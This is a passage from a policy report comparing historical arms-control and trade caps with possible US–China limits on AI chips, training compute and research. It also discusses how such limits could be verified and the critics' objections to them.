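
A threshold for rented computing will probably need as much revision as CoCom's limits on computers did. It is also harder to enforce than a ban on shipments, because a data centre can change customers long after a chip arrives. The rule covers such changes, but it can be enforced only if someone detects them.

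### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap depend on which models one compares. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of ability into one index, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

A few months earlier, Epoch had estimated that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best models of any kind by only about three months on average. This estimate measures how quickly the public can get hold of a given ability, and it includes models from American companies such as Meta, which made some of the best downloadable models in 2023 and 2024. The seven-month figure instead compares two countries, but many people treat the two figures as interchangeable because most of the leading downloadable models are now Chinese.

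Both estimates compare published models. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider. Test scores can also make a follower look closer than it is, since a company can train a model on the kind of questions in well-known tests. And a small gap between the best models is weak evidence of how many copies each country can run at once, which depends on chips.

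The gap in chips is much larger. In December 2025 Christopher McGuire, the former arms control official, estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. He expected the figure to fall to 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. These percentages leave out other Chinese chipmakers and Nvidia's American competitors.

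Other estimates count chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. But Gregory Allen of CSIS had reported in March that Huawei already held more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip. TSMC had made them for other companies and said it had not known they were for Huawei. Huawei's best chip uses two dies, so this stock was enough for about a million chips. Estimates of how many chips Huawei can assemble will therefore be far higher than estimates of how many Chinese factories can make, at least until the stock runs out.

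These figures support part of the case for export controls. If Kessler was right, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong were three times as many AI chips as Huawei could make in 2025. But Chinese companies, with far fewer chips, have stayed within about a year of the American leaders, so limits on chips have not produced an equally large gap between models.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry.

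In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which was narrow and had no means of verification. They also gave up little by making it, because neither had said it wanted to let a machine make that decision.

Trump's meeting with Xi in Busan in 2025 was mainly about trade. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also created a Board of Trade for goods that neither country considers sensitive, so it does not cover advanced chips.

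Assessments of the Beijing summit differed mostly in tone. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited it with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that strategic competition "remains unchanged" and that future meetings would manage tensions rather than resolve them. Heritage was right about the summit's results, whereas Fudan was describing a process.

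### The "super intelligence" accord

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the first standing arrangements on AI. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

The two countries had not agreed on how to handle machines far more capable than people, although the wording suggests they had. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The Commerce Department now uses the term even for chips and servers.

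The Chinese government published its own list of eight outcomes, reproduced in People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the subject "AI" throughout. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list does not mention this, so the two governments may not agree on the term.

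Neither government's description defines an "incident" or requires anyone to report one. An incident might be an AI system breaking into another country's computers, or a military system behaving unpredictably near a border. A channel could keep either from being mistaken for a deliberate attack if officials use it promptly and the other side believes them.

### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

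Bessent's account leaves the agreement's scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first wording would forbid an air-defence system from shooting down a drone without asking an operator, but the second might allow it as a minor action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

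Bessent stressed that the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI. That probably made it easier to reach, since it requires neither country to give up any capability. His department had just helped write the rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. That rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### A truce without agreed limits

A managed rivalry would need some shared understanding of what each side may have, like the launcher limits of 1972. The United States and China have no such understanding for AI. The only ratio between them was in the H200 rule, which the United States wrote alone and which became largely irrelevant when China refused most of the chips.

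The relationship resembles a short truce. In September the leaders extended the trade truce by only two months. They can still change their chip and rare earth policies without breaking any promise about AI, and some Americans want to widen the U.S. lead before making such promises.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, offered a more hopeful interpretation, telling the Associated Press that the new working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Washington and Moscow also started with communication, setting up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit missiles. But by 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles, and both sides could count each other's launchers from space.

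The first test will come early in 2027. The extended trade truce expires in January, and data centres have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain licences for their Chinese customers.

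## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The American chip limits on China are four years old, while each of the five earlier attempts to limit a rival lasted at least ten years.

| Case | What it limited | Number used | Allies? | How the parties checked | In force | Who left first | Where the effort went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Battleships and carriers; other warships from 1930 | 5:5:3 | Only Britain and Japan, who gave up their alliance at the conference | Own intelligence | 1922–36 | Japan | Cruisers, submarines, carriers |
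| CoCom | Advanced goods sold to the Soviet bloc | Item lists; speed limits for computers | Sellers yes, target no | Export licences, intelligence | 1950–94 | Nobody; members dissolved it | Copying, illicit purchases |
| US–Soviet missile limits | Launchers and missile defences | 1,710 and about 2,360 launchers; two defence sites each, later one | No | Satellites; inspectors from 1987 | 1972–2002 (ABM Treaty); last treaty expired in 2026 | United States | More warheads per missile |
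| Semiconductor Agreement | Chip prices and market shares | Minimum price per company; 20% foreign share | Yes | Cost reports, export licences, sales figures | 1986–96 | Neither; Japan saw no need to renew | DRAM factories in South Korea |
| Aircraft agreement | Government aid | 33% of development cost; 3% of industry turnover for indirect aid | Yes | Each side's own reports | 1992–2004 | United States | Research funding, share purchases |
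| Chip limits on China | Power of chips sold and, from 2026, their total | Half of American shipments, per chip model | No | Export licences, laboratory tests | Since 2022 | Still in force | Chinese chips, smuggling, renting abroad |

How long an arrangement lasted is a rough measure of its success. CoCom lasted 44 years partly because the Soviet Union was never a party to it and so could not withdraw. CoCom's members also kept raising the limits on computers. The four negotiated caps make a fairer comparison.

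### What helped a cap last

The naval and missile treaties limited large objects that a rival could count from a distance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this matters with a model of a state that is tempted to arm in secret. Leaving out the model's discounting of the future, the state keeps to a deal without inspections if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance. A state that secretly arms loses S if it succeeds or gets caught. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

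If S is 10, G is 100 and k is 1, the other side needs a 37 percent chance of detecting a round of arming that has a 5 percent chance of success, and an 89 percent chance of detecting one that has a 10 percent chance of success. Battleships took years to build, so ordinary spying was good enough, and the British Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting them.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces between the wars but agreed on none. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, so spies could not tell who was complying. Inspectors could have told, and the Allies had used them successfully in defeated Germany. But Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its military stocks were, because France was relying on British help against Germany.

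Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded once satellites had improved. The INF Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles that satellites could miss, so it needed inspectors. American negotiators made inspections acceptable by asking for access to only one missile factory and using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others made there.

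The aircraft agreement fits this explanation less well. It lasted twelve years, almost as long as the naval treaties, even though nobody could measure indirect subsidies. In the model's terms, G was small, since a hidden research grant could reduce the other side's sales but not its security. Both sides could therefore tolerate the uncertainty. Counting probably matters more when the technology is more dangerous.

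All four negotiated caps also gave the weaker side a concession. Japan got a ban on new American bases in the western Pacific in 1922 and escaped heavy dumping duties in 1986. The Soviet Union got limits on American missile defences, and Europe kept the aid it had already promised Airbus. *The Purposes of Arms Control* similarly argues that successful limits have served several purposes at once. Because every negotiated cap in the table included a concession, the table cannot show how much sooner the caps would have ended without one.

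Dependence did more to get caps started than to keep them going. Japan needed American customers in 1986, so the threat of tariffs worked. Ten years later it still relied on the United States for defence, but it let the semiconductor agreement lapse. CoCom, by contrast, lasted for decades after the threat of losing American aid had weakened. A dependent state also has a reason to end its dependence, as China is trying to do in chips.

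### Do caps break when the capped side catches up?

A cap should last longer when the rivals' ranking is stable, because a follower that catches up has less reason to accept the old terms, and a leader that falls behind may want new ones. The aircraft agreement fits this pattern best. The United States withdrew the year after Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing, although by then the United States could also turn to stricter WTO rules.

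The naval treaties fit only in part. Japan had not overtaken the United States and could not match its shipyards. According to Maurer and Maurer, Japan's naval leaders believed that American economic strength would matter little if politicians lacked the will to use it. Japan's existing fleet was closer in size to the American fleet than the treaty ratio provided, because Congress had not paid for the full American share. But in 1934 the Senate voted 65 to 18 to build the navy up to treaty strength within seven years, as Time reported. In November Carl Vinson, who chaired the House naval committee, said he would seek money for five ships for every three that Japan started, according to the newspaper report *America and Japan*. Japan still gave notice of withdrawal the next month.

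The other four cases fit badly:

- In missiles, the Soviet Union's arrival at parity made a deal possible. The United States left the ABM Treaty thirty years later, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.
- The Semiconductor Agreement capped the country that already led in memory chips, and it expired after the American industry had recovered.
- CoCom ended after its target had collapsed. The pattern does work for some individual products, since members dropped controls on personal computers once the bloc could buy or assemble them elsewhere.
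- China is turning away American chips while it is still far behind in making its own.

A leader may also leave a cap because it no longer fears the follower, as the United States did in 2002. More accurately, caps end when one side expects to do better without them. This rule is less useful for prediction, because a government's expectations are much easier to work out after it has left.

A third country can also undermine a cap, even when the relative position of the two signatories has barely changed. New START never limited China's arsenal, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names American worries about China's nuclear build-up as one of the two main obstacles to extending the treaty, along with Russia's war in Ukraine.

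### Side effects compared

In every case, the parties found substitutes, and which ones they chose depended on what the limit didn't count. Limits on launchers led countries to put more warheads on each one, and limits on direct aid led governments to give research grants instead. When a supplier limited sales, the buyer copied the product, smuggled it or used it abroad.

Finding substitutes for what a treaty restricted could also undo the bargain that had made its cap acceptable. American admirals responded to the ban on new Pacific bases by asking for ships that could operate without them. By the mid-1930s the navy was getting submarines and carriers with twice the range of earlier ones, according to Roger Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute. Japan's departure from the treaty also freed the United States to build the bases.

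Third parties gained most when they could sell the same product without accepting the limit, as Korean memory makers did after 1986 and Taiwanese computer makers did under CoCom. They had less opportunity to gain from the 1922 naval treaty because it already included the five strongest naval powers, and a rival navy was much harder to create than a competing chip or computer.

Collusion among producers was a serious problem only in the Semiconductor Agreement, where a government asked competing companies to restrict output and raise prices. The naval treaties had no comparable effect because governments both owned the fleets and paid for them. A cap on a commercial product is more likely to raise the profits of the companies it is meant to restrain.

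Resentment was worst in the Japanese navy. The public could easily see from the 5:3 ratio that Japan ranked below the United States. In November 1934 Japan's ambassador, Hirosi Saito, called the ratio system "inappropriate" in a speech in Philadelphia and asked for a common upper limit (the newspaper report *No Ratios*). Dingman argues that years of negotiating over naval strength had turned fleets into a measure of status. The chip agreement also annoyed many Japanese, but the companies it restrained were making large profits, a consolation the naval officers lacked.

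### McGuire's claim about unequal rivals

Chris McGuire wants the United States to widen its AI lead before negotiating limits with China. In a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he wrote that no two states of unequal strength had ever made an arms control agreement on a critical technology in which the leader gave up its overall advantage. He added that no such agreement had constrained the weaker state "before that state had concluded the race was lost". *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) repeats the claim under a subheading saying that arms control "succeeded only between equals". The subheading overstates the claim, since McGuire allows for unequal deals with a rival that has given up the race.

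The five-power treaty of 1922 falls outside McGuire's claim, which covers bilateral arms control, but it still supports his reasoning. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who accepted the ratio for Japan, said that even if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". Austen Chamberlain, Britain's finance minister, also expected the Americans to win a naval race. Britain had the largest fleet but expected to lose that lead when it accepted formal equality with the United States. Dingman notes that the treaty in practice prolonged British superiority.

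The 1922 case also shows that a rival that has conceded a race may re-enter it under new leaders. Kato Kanji's faction later reversed Japan's decision to give the race up, although American industry was still far larger than Japan's.

The 1986 chip agreement was bilateral but was not arms control. Japan was winning in memory chips when it signed, so it had not given up. It accepted limits because the United States could hurt its other exports. The agreement would be a weak counterexample to a broader claim about all strategic technologies, because it restricted prices and market shares but left Japan free to develop better chips. The aircraft agreement is a stronger counterexample, because Europe accepted a ceiling on aid while Airbus was smaller than Boeing and still trying to catch up.

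The hardest case for McGuire is not in the table. In June 1935 Britain accepted a German proposal to limit Germany's fleet permanently to 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) allowed Germany 45 percent in submarines, and up to 100 percent if it gave notice and discussed the matter first. This was a bilateral limit on a strategic weapon between unequal navies. The German Government later said, in a self-serving account, that it had offered the ratio to secure lasting friendship with Britain, a motive that involves neither parity nor an admission of defeat.

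McGuire could reply that the limit constrained Germany very little. The Treaty of Versailles had banned German submarines, so the 1935 agreement allowed Germany to expand. Germany denounced the agreement less than four years later, in April 1939, and Britain objected that it contained no provision for doing so, according to the newspaper report *Naval Treaty*.

McGuire's definition of parity is also flexible. He counts SALT I as a deal between equals because the American lead in warheads offset the Soviet lead in launchers. With enough categories to choose from, almost any bargain can look equal afterwards. His claim is more convincing when evidence from before the signing shows what the weaker side believed, as it does for Kato Tomosaburo.

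A narrower version of the claim is still important for AI. A state that hopes to catch up is unlikely to sign an arms agreement that would stop it from trying. It may accept a limit well above its current strength, as Germany did. Outside arms control, it may accept a tighter limit if the other side can offer or threaten something it values enough.

### What six cases cannot show

All six caps took effect, so the table leaves out attempts that failed. One such failure was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). That rejection supports McGuire's view, but it would not appear in a list of signed agreements. Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare, so six working examples make it look much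 easier than it is. A wider selection would also include limits on how states use weapons. *AI and Arms Control* notes that the ban on blinding lasers has held remarkably well, whereas attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed.

The six cases in the table are also too few to separate the causes, since four features that can each be present or absent make sixteen combinations. The United States took part in all six, so some of the patterns may reflect American politics rather than rivalry in general.

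Most of the caps also ended for several reasons. Dingman attributes part of the collapse of the naval caps to a change in economic thinking. Governments cut spending on warships in the 1920s because they thought doing so would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they thought building warships would.

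## What an AI agreement would limit and how compliance would be checked

The naval and missile treaties lasted partly because each side could count the other's ships and launchers. An AI agreement could limit the number of chips each country owns, the computing power used to train each model, the models' results on tests, or the pace of AI research. Chips are the easiest to count, but their number is a poor guide to what a country's AI can do. Limits on test results or research would more directly address what governments fear, but to prove it was complying, a country would have to show its rival some of its most valuable secrets.

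### Chips owned

AI chips differ in speed, so a treaty would need a common unit. Researchers often use the "H100-equivalent", the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips calculate equally fast, although the H200 has faster memory.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and another 1.12 million only as far as China. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 percent of the total, and a secret project would need far fewer.

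A treaty that counts chips would also have to specify which country's total includes chips rented abroad, such as those a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. The count also would not reflect software improvements, which let a country do more with the chips it has.

### Computing used in training

A treaty could instead limit the computing used for any one model, usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the computing used for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

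A limit on training would not cover everything that makes a model useful. Developers can improve a finished model by letting it use more computing on each answer, and they can run more copies of it. Better training data also helps, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data. A follower can get some of that data from the leader. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones.

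### Test results

A limit on what models can do would address governments' concerns most directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Tests could therefore reveal a violation only after the forbidden model existed.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a test would be trustworthy only if inspectors knew they were testing the model actually in use and neither side could steal the model or the test. A protected area on a chip, which runs only code that both sides have approved, could help meet these requirements. But existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined government, and the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

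A capability limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look weak, because a country close to its limit would want low test scores rather than the high ones companies want now.

### The pace of AI research

If AI systems do more of the work of designing better AI systems, governments may want to limit that research directly, although it has no obvious unit of measurement. A treaty could limit the number of researchers or the computing power available for experiments, but neither would measure how quickly ideas improve.

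Small experiments are especially hard to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation that found about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Larger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers need them because many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one.

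Scher lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors and automatic code checks. These measures would be easier to apply while people still do most of the research, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to advance the field. AI systems that do research would be easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

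### Turning a chip ratio into a lag

Suppose a treaty lets the leader keep 100 chips and the follower 60, the 5:3 ratio of 1922. Better algorithms let both do more with the same chips. If g is the yearly improvement, then after t years the follower's 60 chips can do what 60 × gᵗ chips could do at the start. The follower reaches the leader's original level when gᵗ equals 100/60. For any ratio R,

t = ln R / ln g

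With g = 3, a 5:3 ratio gives 0.46 years, or about five and a half months.

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6, with a range of 1 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.22, based on how fast the cost of running models with equal performance on one test has fallen. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It measures how quickly it becomes possible to match an existing model with less computing, which is close to the follower's situation.

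| Leader's chips to follower's | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:3 | 8.8 months | 5.6 months | 3.4 months | 1.5 months |
| 2:1 | 12.0 months | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.0 months |
| 10:1 | 39.9 months | 25.2 months | 15.4 months | 6.7 months |

If the treaty freezes both countries' chips and their algorithms improve equally fast, the follower will keep reaching the leader's old level but stay the same number of months behind. A limit on the ratio of chips therefore also limits the lag. With g = 6, a 5:3 ratio would keep China about three and a half months behind the United States, half the average gap that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. To preserve today's lead, the American government would have to ask for a much more unequal ratio than the one Japan's navy resented.

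The result is very different if only the follower's chips are frozen. Suppose the leader starts with the 5:3 advantage and its training computing keeps growing fivefold a year. The follower would then need 2.9 years to reach the level the leader reaches in one year if g = 3, and 2.2 years if g = 6.

The formula assumes that both countries start with equally good algorithms and use the same share of their chips for training. It also ignores copying, which may be why the real gap is smaller than the difference in chip production suggests. If China had only a twentieth of American computing power, roughly McGuire's estimate of Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's in 2025, the formula would put it 20 months behind even with g = 6, but the measured gap is seven months. The comparison is rough because China also has chips that it bought, rented or smuggled.

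The most doubtful assumption is that g stays the same however many chips a country has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important advances help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years, but at very small scales the gain could be only 20-fold. This effect would be very small for a country with 60 percent of the leader's computing, but a country with 10 percent might improve more slowly than the table implies.

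A long freeze could also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit on computing, they might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs. That would be another case of substitution, and it would make the limit harder to enforce.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft US–Chinese treaty. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want to halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades, rather than balance two rivals, but a treaty meant to preserve a balance would need many of the same provisions.

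| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Smaller training runs | Above 10²² FLOP | Approval by American and Chinese inspectors; approved methods only |
| Connecting or storing chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared, monitored sites |

Scher and colleagues would limit the computing used to train new models to about a hundredth of that used in the largest training runs so far, which is less than the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek-V3 needed. Countries could keep using their existing models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they chose computing because it is easier to define and measure.

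Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, they could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Algorithmic progress would soon make that margin too small. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then two years into the treaty those 16 chips would need only 81 days to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if progress continued until one consumer chip could train a dangerous model, limits on computing would probably become unworkable.

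Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips, bring them into declared sites and register them. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

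An executive council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would do the daily work, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a threshold, but the change would need the council's approval to last longer than 30 days. The veto protects both countries from being outvoted, but it could let the limits weaken, because if algorithms improved despite the research restrictions, the country that benefited could block a lower threshold.

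The draft would set the same training limits for both countries but would not equalise their stocks of chips, so the country with more chips could run more copies of its existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would still give up its technological lead, and that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which named a limit on training compute. Those limits ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. That thousandfold difference equals more than six years of algorithmic progress if g is 3, or nearly four if g is 6.

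### Finding the chips

New chips would be fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China's own chip factories are an exception, and a bilateral treaty would require inspectors to work inside them.

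Existing chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, chiefly by satellite. Smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. A 2023 study estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need, while 10,000 to 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts.

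The 10,000-chip figure is based on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If a government were trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

How much such a site matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, but 10²⁶ operations would take about four months. Nobody could detect and respond to a 28-hour violation in time, so inspectors enforcing the lower limit would have to find the chips before anyone misused them. A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would permit more capable models.

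### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know whether it is training a forbidden model or just answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six approaches but considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

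| Method | What it could detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but needs development |
| Power meters and similar sensors, plus repeating some of the work | Undeclared computing, or results that inspectors cannot reproduce | Could fit existing chips; needs new sensors and a computer centre both sides trust |
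| Whistleblower programmes | Secret sites and false declarations | Close to ready; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Close to ready; people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and other violations | Already in use; others cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues conclude that each approach could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, and that several together would be more reliable. But until engineers make substantial progress on the technical methods, a determined government could probably evade them.

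Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler measure, which is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does, so the slowed chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building, but they would not need to read any code.

Physical inspections could also begin now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as feasible but labour-intensive, and notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring. Monitoring through the chips themselves is further off. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip features able to withstand a foreign government would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen little progress a year later.

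Governments could practise verification before they had a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing methods such as on-site and video inspections on exported chips first. This would give engineers experience, but China might see the inspections as part of American export controls because they began as a way to enforce them. A joint study would be a less threatening start. A group that included American and Chinese researchers published one in November 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* examines how the two countries could check each other's AI safety commitments.

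### What inspectors would learn

Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they can also weaken the state that admits the inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is therefore possible only if inspections are likely enough to detect cheating and do not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it learned. If every inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal that much, no deal is possible, even when both states would prefer one to an arms race.

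One of their examples is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments therefore could not be sure that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 war.

The problem could be worse in AI because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model itself, without having to build it as he would a battleship he had seen. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but developers would have to show them all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP and supply copies of the model on request. The register of chip sites would also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in a few places, where they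 are easier to disable if a country breaks the treaty, but a country worried about a surprise attack would see that as a reason not to sign.

Limits on chip numbers would reveal the least to inspectors, who could count hardware without seeing what it was running. Inspectors checking a training run would learn something about the developer's methods, and those testing a model would need some access to it. Limits on research could require inspectors to read researchers' plans and question them about their work.

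Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing governments or companies to reveal their secrets. The missile sensor that inspectors used under the INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent. Baker and colleagues want something similar for AI, with data analysed confidentially by equipment that both countries have examined. But much of this equipment does not yet exist, and human inspectors, who are available now, are the method most likely to expose secrets. An agreement signed soon would probably have to begin with chip counts or rely on much more intrusive inspections than governments usually allow.

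### The case against counting and capping

Some critics reject the whole approach. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". According to the paper, the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers inside it) doesn't reliably indicate its abilities, and research that obeys a treaty looks the same as research that breaks it.

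R Street fears that a rival might openly leave a treaty after the other side has planned around its limits, as Japan did in the 1930s, or stay in it and cheat secretly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a huge secret weapons programme while other countries complied. R Street therefore recommends regular talks and crisis channels, but no binding limits.

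Dodge and Hochberg go further and call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. They argue that AI is a general capability and that the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, with no change that an inspector could see. States compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg consider none of these "amenable to inspections or ceilings".

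Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, but the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. China is behind in chips and leading models, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people.

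AI's many uses are a strong objection to a treaty that tries to separate peaceful from military models. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and think a complete ban on military AI would be unworkable, but they include limits on computing hardware among the possible ways to verify narrower agreements. Inspectors enforcing a limit on chips or training would not need to know whether a model was used to write legal briefs or attack computers. The largest groups of chips are also few and visible enough for outsiders to count.

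The draft treaty sets its limits in operations, so R Street's objection to counting parameters, though correct, does not apply to it. However, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP might become three times as powerful every year, which a 35,000-ton battleship did not. Operations are therefore something like tonnage, but negotiators would have to keep revising the limit or restrict the research that makes it obsolete. R Street's claim that legal and illegal research look alike is most convincing for small experiments, where Scher's evidence supports it. The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker comparison because it had no inspection system, though it is a good argument against signing an AI treaty without one.

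Dodge and Hochberg's claim that nobody can cap computing is hard to reconcile with their own proposal, since export controls also depend on knowing where chips go. A seller can refuse a sale without inspecting anything in China, but Dodge and Hochberg describe how poorly the current controls work, and similar failures would undermine a treaty too. They cite an alleged fraud in Singapore over servers with restricted chips and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

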